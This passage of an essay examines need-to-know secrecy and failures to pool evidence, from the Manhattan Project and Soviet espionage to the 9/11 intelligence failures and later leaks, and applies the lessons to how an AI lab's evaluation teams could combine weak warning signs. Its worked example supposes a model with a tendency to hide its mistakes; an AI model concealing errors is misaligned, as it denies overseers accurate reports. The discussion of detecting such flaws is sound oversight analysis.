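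Even the scientists whom the Interim Committee consulted lacked this information. Oppenheimer testified in 1954, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan." The committee had asked the scientists to recommend how to use the bomb but had not given them the information they needed to compare it with the alternatives.

### Would more knowledge have changed the decision?

Historians disagree about how much secrecy affected the decision to use the bomb, largely because they disagree about why Truman's government used it. Gar Alperovitz, in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1995), argues that Truman and his closest advisers already had good reason to think that Soviet entry into the war, together with an assurance about the emperor, would end the war without an invasion. If so, the government had the relevant facts and went ahead for other reasons, such as impressing the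 Soviet Union. Richard Frank, in *Downfall* (1999), reads intercepted Japanese messages as showing that Japan's leaders were not ready to surrender on terms the Allies could accept. On his reading, the Chicago scientists might have dropped some of their objections to using the bomb if they had seen the messages.

Barton Bernstein argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1995 that American leaders had assumed from the start that they would use the bomb and were not looking for ways to avoid using it. His account best fits what happened to the petition. The superiors of the assistant who filed it considered the decision settled, so delivering the petition earlier would probably have achieved little.

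The case that more knowledge would have mattered is stronger for Truman himself. *The Kyoto Misconception*, a 2020 essay by the historian Alex Wellerstein, argues that Truman misunderstood the first target. Stimson had persuaded him to spare Kyoto because it was a city of civilians, and Truman seems to have taken this to mean that the bomb would hit a military base instead. He wrote in his diary on 25 July that the target would be soldiers and sailors, not women and children. Hiroshima had a large garrison, but most of the people in it were civilians. Some readers see the diary entry as Truman justifying himself, which is possible, since he knew what the bomb could do. If Wellerstein is right, nobody corrected the president because each official who knew the target list assumed that he understood it. Truman also had no outsider to ask, because secrecy had excluded almost everyone else who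 might have pointed out the mistake.

### Soviet espionage

The National Counterintelligence Center found no German spying on the project and no definite sabotage by any enemy. This is weaker evidence for Groves's rule than it seems, because there is little sign that Germany tried hard to break in. The Soviet Union, an ally, did try and succeeded. Counterintelligence agents caught leaks at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories in 1943 and 1944, but they did not learn about the spies at Los Alamos until after the war.

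Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, gave Soviet agents detailed information on the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, independently supplied more, which helped Moscow check Fuchs's reports. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

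The worst leak came from Los Alamos, the one site that had relaxed Groves's rule, and his defenders can cite this in the rule's favor. But Los Alamos also had the secrets most worth stealing, and Fuchs would have known much of what he passed on even under strict need-to-know, because he worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb's detonation. David Greenglass, an army sergeant and machinist, also gave information to the Soviets, although the laboratory did not admit technicians to the colloquium. Compartmentalization limits how much one spy can learn, but it can do little to stop a spy from passing on secrets he needs for his job.

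In *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, Wellerstein disputes the project's reputation as the best-kept secret of the war. Information got out through rumours and press stories as well as spies. He also argues that secrecy spared the project's officials from having to account for their work. Congress funded the bomb unknowingly until early 1944, when Groves's superiors realized they would need at least $600 million for the coming year and briefed a handful of congressional leaders. A review in Inference notes that Wellerstein has never held a security clearance, so his account rests on what the government has released. This limits its detail, but is unlikely to change the conclusion that secrecy was more effective at keeping the project hidden from Congress than from the Soviet Union.

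### Weapon secrets and hazard information

Keeping a method for detonating a plutonium bomb secret protects the country, since the method loses its value once an enemy learns it, and only a few people need it to do their work. But a warning that a tank of solution can start a chain reaction is useful only if the person filling the tank has heard it, so keeping it secret protects nobody if the danger is already in the building.

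Hazard information and weapon information overlap, which is why the colonel at Oak Ridge hesitated. Telling chemists how much uranium they could safely store might have helped a clever one guess what it was for, and some of the numbers would have interested a spy. But Feynman could explain how neutrons behave in water, how far apart to keep the boxes and what cadmium does without describing how to build a bomb. Someone who makes the effort can separate most hazard information from weapon information in this way.

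Instructions alone would have been less effective than explaining why the boxes had to stay apart. A rule limiting the number of boxes in a room would not have covered the boxes on the other side of the wall, and no physicist in New Mexico could have listed every such arrangement in advance. Workers who understand the reason for the rule can spot a danger its author didn't foresee.

Understanding a hazard does not guarantee safety. At Los Alamos, Harry Daghlian in August 1945 and Louis Slotin in May 1946 each accidentally set off a chain reaction while experimenting by hand with the same plutonium core, and both died of radiation sickness. Both understood the physics and took the risk anyway. People who are told about a danger have a chance to avoid it, but they also need procedures that don't depend on a steady hand.

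Applying need-to-know requires judging what other people need to know. This is hardest for information about dangers, because the person judging may not know that the danger exists. AI labs that confine a project to cleared staff, a practice known as tenting, face the same difficulty. An organization can reduce the difficulty by giving someone who understands the hazard access to every compartment where it might occur, with permission to explain it to the people working there. Oak Ridge had no such person until Segrè arrived to correct its measurements.

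## Why divided evidence can hide a pattern

Segrè recognized the danger at Oak Ridge as soon as he saw the tank of solution. In other cases each team has only weak evidence, and even an expert would find nothing alarming in what any one team knows. An organization can then miss a serious problem even though every team reasons correctly.

### Six teams and one flaw

Suppose one in a hundred of a lab's new models has a serious flaw, such as a tendency to hide its mistakes. Six evaluation teams each test a new model for a different warning sign. Each sign turns up in 80% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones.

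The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Here it is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. But the flaw is still unlikely when a team sees the sign. Of 1,000 models, 10 have the flaw and 8 of those show the sign, but so do 198 of the 990 sound models. So 8 of the 206 models that show the sign are flawed, or about 4%.

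The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before any test, the odds of a flaw are 1 to 99. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. One warning sign has a ratio of 4, so it makes the odds 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%, as before. A second sign multiplies them by 4 again if the two are independent, meaning that among flawed models, and among sound ones, seeing one sign makes the other no more or less likely.

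If all six teams see their signs, the odds of a flaw become 4,096 to 99 (4⁶ is 4,096), or a chance of about 98%. The chance is this high because a flawed model would show all six signs about one time in four, while a sound model would do so only once in 15,625 cases.

Suppose the lab's rule is to escalate when the chance of a flaw exceeds 20%. Each team correctly calculates 4% and files its result, so nobody escalates. If two teams had compared results, they would have reached 14%, still too low to escalate, but any three would have reached 39%.

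### What a lower threshold costs

The lab could lower the threshold to 3%, so that any team that sees its sign escalates. But with six teams, at least one will escalate for 74% of sound models. The table compares this approach with having one reviewer combine all six results, for 10,000 models of which 100 are flawed.

| Rule | Flawed models escalated | Sound models escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Each team escalates above 20% | 0 | 0 |
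| Each team escalates above 3% | 100 | 7,305 |
| One reviewer combines all results and escalates above 20% | 66 | 16 |
| One reviewer combines all results and escalates above 10% | 90 | 168 |

With the 3% rule, decision-makers would get about 73 false alarms for each real one, and they would soon treat an escalation as routine. The reviewer does far better with the same evidence, but still misses some flawed models, because a flawed model does not always show every sign. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 20% divided by 80%, so it divides the odds of a flaw by 4. The chance of a flaw is 72% if five teams see their signs and one doesn't, but 14% if four do and two don't.

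### Evidence that overlaps

The 98% figure assumes that each team has separate evidence. If all six had read the same transcript and noticed the same odd remark, they would have only one piece of evidence, and the probability of a flaw would still be 4%. A reviewer who counted their reports as six separate pieces of evidence would wrongly conclude that a flaw was almost certain.

Overlap in what people know can even reverse a conclusion. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating fact. Suppose they start from even odds and each fact has a likelihood ratio of 4 for or against guilt. Each person then has two facts against the suspect and one in favour, and puts the chance of guilt at 80%. Combining the three opinions as if they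 were independent raises it to 98%, because the two incriminating facts are counted three times. Counting each fact once leaves two against the suspect and three in favour, so the correct figure is 20%.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people who hear the same evidence several times fail to allow for the repetition. A reviewer therefore needs to know what evidence each team's finding is based on, as well as how strong the finding is.

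### What each team should send

Engineers have studied a version of this problem, known as decentralized detection, since the early 1980s. Several sensors each observe something but may send only a short message to a centre, which decides what is going on. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended the standard theory of detection to this case. According to Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, the practical motive came from radar, where sending all the raw data from several stations was expensive.

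The main result applies directly to evaluation teams. If the sensors' observations are independent in the sense above and the centre has to choose between two possibilities, each sensor can do no better than calculate its likelihood ratio, compare it with fixed cut-offs, and report which band it falls in. The cut-offs have to suit the centre's decision rather than the sensor's own judgment. Tsitsiklis warns in *Decentralized Detection* that the best messages may be "very poor when viewed as local decisions".

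If the lab asks each of the six teams whether the model is probably flawed, each correctly answers "no" given its own evidence. The lab learns nothing from this, because a team would say "no" whatever it had seen. If the lab instead asks whether each team saw its warning sign, all six answer "yes", and the reviewer can work out that the model has a 98% chance of being flawed. A single "yes" doesn't show that a model is probably flawed, since 96% of the models that prompt one are sound, but the reviewer needs each team's answer to combine the evidence.

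Yes-or-no answers lose more information when evidence varies in strength. Suppose three teams each have evidence that is ten times as likely if the flaw is real as if it isn't, and three others each have evidence that is half as likely. A reviewer counting votes sees a tie, but multiplying the ratios gives 125, which raises the chance of a flaw from 1% to 56%. Teams can sometimes avoid most of this loss without reporting precise figures. Tsitsiklis cites calculations in which four or five possible messages sometimes did almost as well as sending everything.

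The route that evidence takes also matters. In a chain, each sensor combines its own observation with a message from the one before and passes on a new message. Tsitsiklis shows that if the messages are only yes or no and no single observation can be overwhelmingly strong, the chance of error never falls below a certain level, however long the chain. When every sensor reports directly to the centre, the chance of error shrinks exponentially as sensors are added. If the six teams reported in a chain under the 20% rule, the first would tell the second that the risk was below the threshold. The second would learn nothing from this, calculate 4% for itself and pass on the same message, as would all the rest.

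The theory helps much less when evidence overlaps. Finding the best rules is then NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for solving large cases, even with two sensors that each send yes or no. A lab would do better to trace which findings share a source than to look for a formula.

### Why meetings often fail to pool the facts

A lab could instead bring the six teams together in a meeting. Psychologists have tested whether people who hold different facts pool them in discussion. In the classic experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students at Miami University in Ohio chose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A was designed to be the best, with eight positive attributes and four negative ones, while B and C each had four of both.

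In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read only two of A's eight positive attributes, a different pair for each person, but all four negative ones. Each group as a whole still had all the information, and the experimenters had warned everyone that members might have read different things.

Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with seven (18%) of the 38 groups with divided information. Each of those seven groups started with at least two members who already preferred A. Discussion did not help the divided groups. Where the facts had been arranged to favour B, support for A fell from 25% of members before discussion to 20% afterwards, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%.

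Part of Stasser and Titus's explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four members comes up in 76% of discussions, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to remember and mention whatever supports the option they already prefer. When the facts were divided, members left the discussion remembering more of the winning option's good points, most of which they had known beforehand.

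Social rewards add to the problem. In *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) describe experiments in which people rated a partner more highly when the partner confirmed their preference. They also cite a calculation that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly even if members shared every fact, because members judge new facts in light of their first opinion.

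The finding has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions, reports that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Nicholson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 between the share of unique facts a group brought out and the quality of its decision, which is strong by the standards of psychology. In an earlier experiment with three-person groups, Winquist and Larson (1998) found in *Information pooling* that only the discussion of facts held by a single member affected the quality of the decision.

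These experiments probably make pooling evidence look harder than it is at a lab. Stasser and Titus took back the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so members had to rely on memory, whereas evaluation teams can bring their reports. But unlike students choosing a hypothetical president, lab staff also have careers to protect and deadlines to meet.

Encouraging people to share information is not enough. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five a similar task, choosing a city to host a sporting event. Some groups had a facilitator, a person or an AI model, who knew nothing about the cities but urged everyone to contribute and kept track of pros and cons. The AI facilitator got groups to share more information, but neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the groups' decisions. Partial sharing can also fail in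 the six-team example, because two teams that compare notes reach 14% and still have no reason to escalate.

The order of discussion seems to matter more. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups found the best option when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they started with preferences. Groups also did better when members knew who held which information.

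Handing the work to AI agents does not remove the problem. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave 65 such tasks to teams of agents built on 15 different models. The teams were right 30.1% of the time when the facts were divided among them, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The agents could use a fact once one of them mentioned it, but they did not ask what the others knew. Larger teams did worse. Simple communication rules improved the results substantially, and newer models may do better than the ones tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

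### Pooling weak results at an AI lab

The arithmetic and the experiments suggest that a lab should make one person or small group responsible for reviewing all the weak results on a model together. A meeting where team leaders present only their conclusions would not bring those results together. A dissent report at OpenAI would not either, unless its author could see the results that teams had judged too minor to escalate.

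Each team would send the reviewer its result, what the result is based on, and a rough grade of its strength as evidence. Five grades might be enough, ranging from "much more likely if the model is sound" to "much more likely if it is flawed". The team would leave it to the reviewer to judge the model.

The weak point of this scheme is the likelihood ratio, because it is hard to estimate. Engineers can measure how often a radar station raises a false alarm, but a lab has few models with known serious flaws to compare, and an important anomaly may be one nobody has seen before. US intelligence agencies had the same difficulty with the clues they held before the September 2001 attacks. Small errors in the ratios also compound. If each of the six signs is only twice as likely in a flawed model, the combined chance falls from 98% to 39%, and if each is only one and a half times as likely, it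 falls to 10%.

A reviewer who collects only the alarming results will also find patterns that are not there. If a lab ran 60 such tests on a sound model, about 12 would produce a warning sign by chance. Combining the evidence from those 12 alone would make a flaw look certain, while the 48 clean results would show there was almost certainly none. The reviewer therefore needs the clean results as much as the warnings, but teams are less likely to write up clean results.

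When a team reports an unfamiliar anomaly, the most useful question a reviewer can ask is how often the team would expect to see it in a sound model. The team can often check by running the same test on older models that have caused no trouble. If the anomaly is rare in those models and several teams have reported something similar, the reviewer has good reason to order a test designed to tell a flawed model from a sound one, even if nobody can say whether the chance of a flaw is 10% or 98%.

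## Intelligence sharing before and after September 11

After the Manhattan Project, need-to-know became the ordinary rule of American intelligence agencies. Its drawbacks became a public issue after 11 September 2001, when nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Staff at the CIA, which gathers intelligence abroad, and at the FBI, which investigates crime and terrorism inside the United States, had held clues to the plot for months. The 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan panel that reported in 2004, reconstructed who had known what, as did the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of the Justice Department and the CIA. They could often check people's memories against the original cables and emails and computer records of who had opened them.

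### Two men with American visas

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learned that several suspected al-Qaeda members planned to meet in Malaysia. The CIA identified one of them as Khalid al-Mihdhar, a Saudi, and in early January 2000 obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a visa for repeated visits to the United States. He had given New York as his destination.

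One morning, an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit began drafting a message to tell FBI headquarters and the New York office about the visa. That afternoon, a CIA desk officer added a note asking him to hold off "for now", on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief. About a week later, the agent emailed the deputy chief to ask whether the message was "a no go" or whether he should rewrite it. Investigators found no reply, and the CIA never sent the message. The agent could not tell the FBI informally either, because FBI staff at the CIA needed permission to pass on what they learned there, even by telephone.

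About three hours after adding the note, the desk officer told several CIA stations that someone had passed copies of Mihdhar's travel documents to the FBI. She could not later remember who had told her this, and investigators found nothing to confirm it. Anyone at the CIA who read her cable had reason to think the FBI already knew.

The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) suggests that the message stopped because it was in the wrong format or needed editing, but the Justice Department's investigators could not find a reason. The CIA's explanation fits the agent's offer to rewrite the message but does not account for the missing reply. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House in 2001, suggested in a 2011 interview that CIA officers had withheld the news on purpose because they hoped to recruit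 the two men. The CIA's former director, George Tenet, and two colleagues denied this, and Clarke had no direct evidence for it. If Clarke is right, this was concealment and not structural secrecy.

In March 2000 the CIA learned that one of Mihdhar's companions, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. By then the two agencies' knowledge had begun to diverge, as the table shows.

| Date | What people at the CIA knew | What FBI staff outside the CIA knew |
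|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Mihdhar had an American visa | Mihdhar had met other suspects in Malaysia |
| March 2000 | Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January | Nothing about the flight |
| From May 2000 | Nothing further, because they had stopped looking | An informant in San Diego had two Saudi lodgers called Nawaf and Khalid |
| January 2001 | A source had recognized an al-Qaeda leader called Khallad in a photograph from Malaysia | Khallad had helped direct the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship |

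The source misidentified the man in the photograph, who was Hazmi, although Khallad had been in Malaysia. The lodgers in San Diego were Mihdhar and Hazmi, using their real names. The informant's FBI handler heard their first names but did not try to learn their surnames, since he had no reason to suspect them.

In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004), the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI staff on loan to the CIA had no written description of their role. CIA employees believed that at least one of the FBI staff was there to make sure the FBI received what it needed, but the FBI staff did not think this was their job.

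The two agencies came closest to combining their knowledge on 11 June 2001, when FBI agents investigating the Cole bombing met in New York with visitors from both agencies' headquarters. An FBI analyst showed the agents photographs taken in Malaysia, and they asked who the men were and why anyone had followed them. The analyst had NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents knew well, but she believed she could not share them. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and the link to Khallad. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

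### The wall

The FBI analyst withheld the NSA reports because of "the wall", the separation between investigators who gathered intelligence and those who built criminal cases. The wall began with a reasonable legal concern. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), a special court can approve wiretaps and searches of foreign agents without the evidence of a crime that an ordinary warrant requires. Prosecutors who directed this surveillance could use it to avoid the ordinary rules, and a judge might then refuse to admit the evidence. Courts therefore asked whether the surveillance's "primary purpose" had been to gather intelligence.

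In 1995 the Justice Department issued written procedures for contact between FBI intelligence investigators and the department's prosecutors. The procedures were less strict than their reputation suggests, allowing prosecutors to give advice and requiring the FBI to notify them of signs of a serious federal crime. But the Justice Department office that handled FISA applications discouraged contact, and the FBI's deputy director warned agents that ignoring that office would be a "career stopper". The FBI also began to separate its intelligence agents from its criminal agents, although the procedures dealt with contact between agents and prosecutors.

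In 2000 the FISA court learned of errors in about 100 applications, many of them about how well the FBI had separated its intelligence agents from its criminal investigators. The court began requiring FBI staff who read FISA material to certify that they understood they needed its approval to share the material with criminal investigators. The NSA had to mark any report based on FISA surveillance. To avoid the delay of checking each report, it put a restriction on sharing on every counterterrorism report it sent to the FBI. The restriction made an exception for direct threats to life, but this helped only if the reader already recognized the threat.

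Each of these steps added a margin of safety to the one before. Employees risked their careers by sharing too much but risked nothing by sharing too little, so when in doubt they usually stayed silent. By 2001 some New York agents described the result as a maze that nobody understood. In November 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that neither FISA nor the Constitution had ever required the wall.

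The misunderstanding did the most damage in August 2001. On the 21st an FBI analyst at the CIA found the old cable about Hazmi's flight, and the next day the immigration service told her that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. The analyst from the June meeting asked the New York office to find him, but marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days. One of the Cole agents offered to help, and he replied angrily that "someday someone will die" when she told him that criminal investigators could not take part and that he had to destroy his copy of the request.

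The 9/11 Commission concluded that the agent could have joined the search because the existing Cole case already covered Mihdhar and the NSA had approved giving the agent its information. Mihdhar had also committed a crime by falsely claiming on his latest visa application that he had never visited the United States. Unrestricted records proved the claim was false, but nobody noticed.

The New York office gave the search to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He was still working on it on 11 September, when Mihdhar and Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The Commission judged that finding them in time would have taken luck as well as skill, even if the search had begun in earnest on 23 August. But it thought that merely detaining them might have derailed the plot.

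### The Phoenix memo and the flight student

The FBI also had two clues about flying lessons, and both were lost within the bureau rather than between it and the CIA. In July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to headquarters that an unusual number of people of interest to investigators were studying aviation in the state. He suspected that bin Laden was sending students to American aviation schools so that they could later sabotage aircraft. He recommended that the FBI contact the schools, ask other intelligence agencies whether they had similar information, and consider obtaining students' visa records.

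Williams's colleagues were allowed to read his memo, but according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, most of the people he had listed as recipients never saw it, because the FBI's computer system alerted only the person assigned to the task. She was an analyst who thought the bin Laden unit should handle it, and an analyst there agreed to research it when she had time. Both analysts also worried that lawyers would object to a search for Middle Eastern students as racial profiling. On 7 August the first analyst marked the task as closed because her unit chief wanted staff to close tasks promptly. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks.

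A week later, FBI agents in Minneapolis began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a Frenchman who was training on a Boeing 747 simulator although he knew little about flying. He could not plausibly explain the $32,000 in his bank account. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa, and the agent in charge of the case suspected that he had planned to hijack a plane.

The agents wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. FBI headquarters thought the evidence was too weak for a criminal warrant and feared that approaching a prosecutor would spoil a later FISA application. A FISA warrant required evidence that he was working for a foreign power, which could include a terrorist group. French officials linked him to Ibn al-Khattab, a rebel leader in Chechnya, but the FBI's lawyers did not think this was enough. When a headquarters agent complained that the Minneapolis office was trying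 to get people "spun up", the Minneapolis supervisor agreed and said he wanted to stop somebody from seizing a plane and flying it into the World Trade Center.

Two other sources could have supplied the missing link. Ahmed Ressam, who had planned to bomb Los Angeles airport and was already cooperating with American investigators, recognized Moussaoui after the attacks as someone he knew from training camps in Afghanistan. British officials had treated an FBI request in August as one of many, and British intelligence obtained similar information on 13 September, after the FBI asked again. The 9/11 Commission believed that information from either source would have settled the argument over the warrant.

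Tenet learned of the arrest on 23 August from a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He did not mention it to anyone at the FBI or the White House, because he regarded it as an FBI matter. Yet the Commission found no evidence that the FBI's acting director or its head of counterterrorism had heard of the case. This is stovepiping, in which information moves up inside one agency without crossing to others. Junior staff had shared the news between the agencies, but the senior officials who were discussing the many threat reports did not.

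The main subject of the Phoenix memo was under investigation because of a suspected connection to Khattab, the same man Moussaoui was linked to. The analyst who studied the memo discounted the connection because Khattab did not take orders from bin Laden, and the lawyers later discounted Moussaoui's link because they were not convinced that Khattab's group counted as a foreign power. Each judgment was defensible by itself. But the unit that first received the memo had only about ten employees and also handled the request to search Moussaoui's laptop, and its chief did not hear of the memo until after the attacks. As with the six evaluation teams, someone who saw both files would have had more reason for concern than someone who saw only one. That person might not have discovered the plot, since Williams wasn't thinking of suicide pilots, but they would have had a good reason to ask for more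 help with Moussaoui.

### From need-to-know to need-to-share

Congress lowered the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations within weeks of the attacks. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 allowed FISA surveillance if gathering foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose" of it, and expressly permitted intelligence officers to work with criminal investigators.

The 9/11 Commission recommended a broader change, from need-to-know to need-to-share, under which agencies would have to justify withholding information. Agencies could punish staff for disclosing too much but not for sharing too little. The Commission also argued that need-to-know assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, and that this assumption no longer held when a fact from Malaysia might matter to an agent in New York.

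The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 adopted much of this. It created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies and gave the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from different agencies work with information from all of them, a legal basis. It also ordered the president to create an "information sharing environment", a set of common rules and connected systems for terrorism information that would include federal, state and local authorities and private companies. The agencies were to keep their own databases but make them easier to access.

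Intelligence Community Directive 501, which the director issued in January 2009, turned the idea into a duty. Agencies had a "responsibility to provide", and their staff had responsibilities to look for relevant information and request it. The directive distinguished between discovering that a report exists and reading it. An agency had to make almost everything it collected discoverable by cleared staff at other agencies. If one of them asked to read a report, the agency had to presume they needed it, and it could refuse only for a stated reason, such as danger to a source. The director could settle disputes.

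### Did sharing improve?

The clearest improvements were in the systems for sharing information. In 2003 the government's auditors counted twelve separate watch lists at nine agencies, and the government then set up a centre to consolidate them. After that, if the CIA submitted the name of someone in Mihdhar's position, both border officers and the FBI would have access to it. In 2017 the auditors removed terrorism information sharing from their list of high-risk government problems, where it had been since 2005. The same year, a joint review by three inspectors general found that agencies were committed to sharing information but still needed to coordinate better.

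These mostly measure whether information could be shared. It is much harder to measure whether sharing it prevented attacks, because agencies keep many successes secret and nobody can know how a plot would have ended without the reforms. The period also brought larger budgets, more analysts and a war against al-Qaeda, any of which might explain a lack of attacks.

The reforms were tested more directly on 25 December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with explosives in his underwear. A month earlier, his father had told the American embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had fallen in with extremists in Yemen. The NSA had separately learned that al-Qaeda in Yemen was preparing an attack and had discussed using a Nigerian for it. A White House review found that analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had access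 to all the important facts, but nobody had put them together. A misspelling of his name also led the State Department to believe at first that he had no valid visa. The reforms had let more people see the intelligence they needed to notice the pattern without making anyone responsible for following it up.

### Three leaks

Wider sharing also let one dishonest or disaffected person take much more information. After 2001 the State Department put many of its diplomatic cables on SIPRNet, a Defense Department network for information classified up to secret, so that soldiers and analysts could use them. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, worked on that country but could read reports from embassies all over the world. In 2009 and 2010 she used the network to copy more than 700,000 documents, including about 250,000 cables, and gave them to the website WikiLeaks.

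The State Department responded by disconnecting its cable database from SIPRNet. That prevented a repeat but also cut off everyone who had been using the cables properly. The Defense Department blocked most of the network's computers from copying files to discs and drives.

In October 2011 President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on the security of classified networks. It required agencies to appoint a senior official responsible for both sharing and protecting classified information, and to set up programmes for detecting "insider threats", meaning staff who misuse their access. It also created a steering committee and a national task force to oversee this work. The duty to share remained, but an agency could now be blamed for leaking as well as for withholding, and a leak is easier to trace to a particular official than an attack that better sharing might have prevented.

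Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 exposed a different weakness, which is that system administrators can often reach files unrelated to their own tasks. Snowden was a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the NSA. The House intelligence committee later estimated that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, and journalists published only a small part of them. According to officials who spoke to Reuters in 2013, the NSA had not yet installed its newest leak-detection software at his site in Hawaii. The agency afterwards required two people to be present for some administrative tasks and planned to automate most administrators' jobs. Snowden said he had acted to inform the public. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, a programme he had revealed, went beyond what Congress had authorized.

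Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old who maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. His leaders had encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work, much as Feynman had explained the bomb to his soldiers at Los Alamos. Supervisors had seen Teixeira taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop searching for it. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit knew of as many as four suspicious incidents, but few had the full picture, and some of those who had it chose not to report it.

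The Pentagon reacted by tightening control of its secure rooms and cutting the lists of people who received sensitive briefings. Of the three leaks, only Manning's resulted fairly directly from need-to-share. Snowden and Teixeira got much of their access by maintaining the systems, so a stricter rule for analysts would not have stopped them.

### Access or attention?

Some scholars of intelligence doubt that access was the main problem in 2001. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, had argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the most serious mistakes in famous intelligence failures were usually made by the officials who received the information, and seldom by those who collected it. More information can make this worse, since officials have limited time to read it. In *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), Betts added that some failures are unavoidable because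 reforms that prevent one kind of mistake tend to make another more likely.

In *Spying Blind* (2007), Amy Zegart blames the agencies' failure to adapt after the Cold War. She identifies 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the plot, and traces the missed chances to the agencies' structure, culture and career incentives. Studies published between 1991 and 2001 had made 340 recommendations for improving the two agencies, and by her count the government had fully carried out only 35.

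The investigators' findings support much of this. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that between January and March 2000 some 50 to 60 people, including FBI staff on loan, read at least one of six cables about Mihdhar's and Hazmi's travel. In its chapter on foresight and hindsight, the 9/11 Commission pointed out that the CIA's counterterrorism centre had never drawn up a list of signs that terrorists were planning to use aircraft as weapons, such as suspects training to fly large jets. The warning system was therefore not set up to detect the facts in the Phoenix memo or the Moussaoui case. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, told the Commission he wished he had had 500 analysts studying threats from bin Laden instead of two.

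The best reply is that the 50 or 60 readers had no reason to pursue the facts they had. CIA officers tended to follow places, and once Mihdhar had left Malaysia, the officers responsible for that region moved on to other work. FBI agents followed people, and those on the Cole case had reason to pursue Mihdhar because they knew the network he belonged to. At a June 2001 meeting they were already asking the right questions about him, but they lacked the facts, some of which two people in the room could have supplied.

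Moussaoui's case supports both sides, since a man who could have identified him was already talking to the government and nobody thought to ask him. The Phoenix memo supports Betts, because its readers had full access but too little time. The attempted bombing of 2009 supports him more strongly, because by then the agencies had largely solved the access problem. Sharing was therefore necessary in 2001 but would not have been enough. Wider access mostly increases the number of people who can leak unless someone also has the time and the duty to read.

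### Sharing a warning without sharing everything

The Commission had foreseen the risk of leaks. It recommended writing each report first in the most shareable form that was still useful, letting staff at any agency search for it, and keeping a record of who looked at what. Each of these measures would have helped before 2001, though none is complete.

A tailored version of a report can warn a reader while protecting its source. The CIA could have told border officers that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected terrorist, held an American visa without mentioning how it had copied his passport. An AI lab could likewise describe what a model did without describing how it had trained the model. But whoever writes the short version has to judge what the reader needs, and that judgment failed at Oak Ridge. The CIA recorded in its internal cables that a source had recognized Khallad, but left this out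 of the edited reports it sent to the FBI. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI officer who handled that source mistakenly believed that the edited reports contained everything. A tailored report should therefore state that it omits information and name a person to ask.

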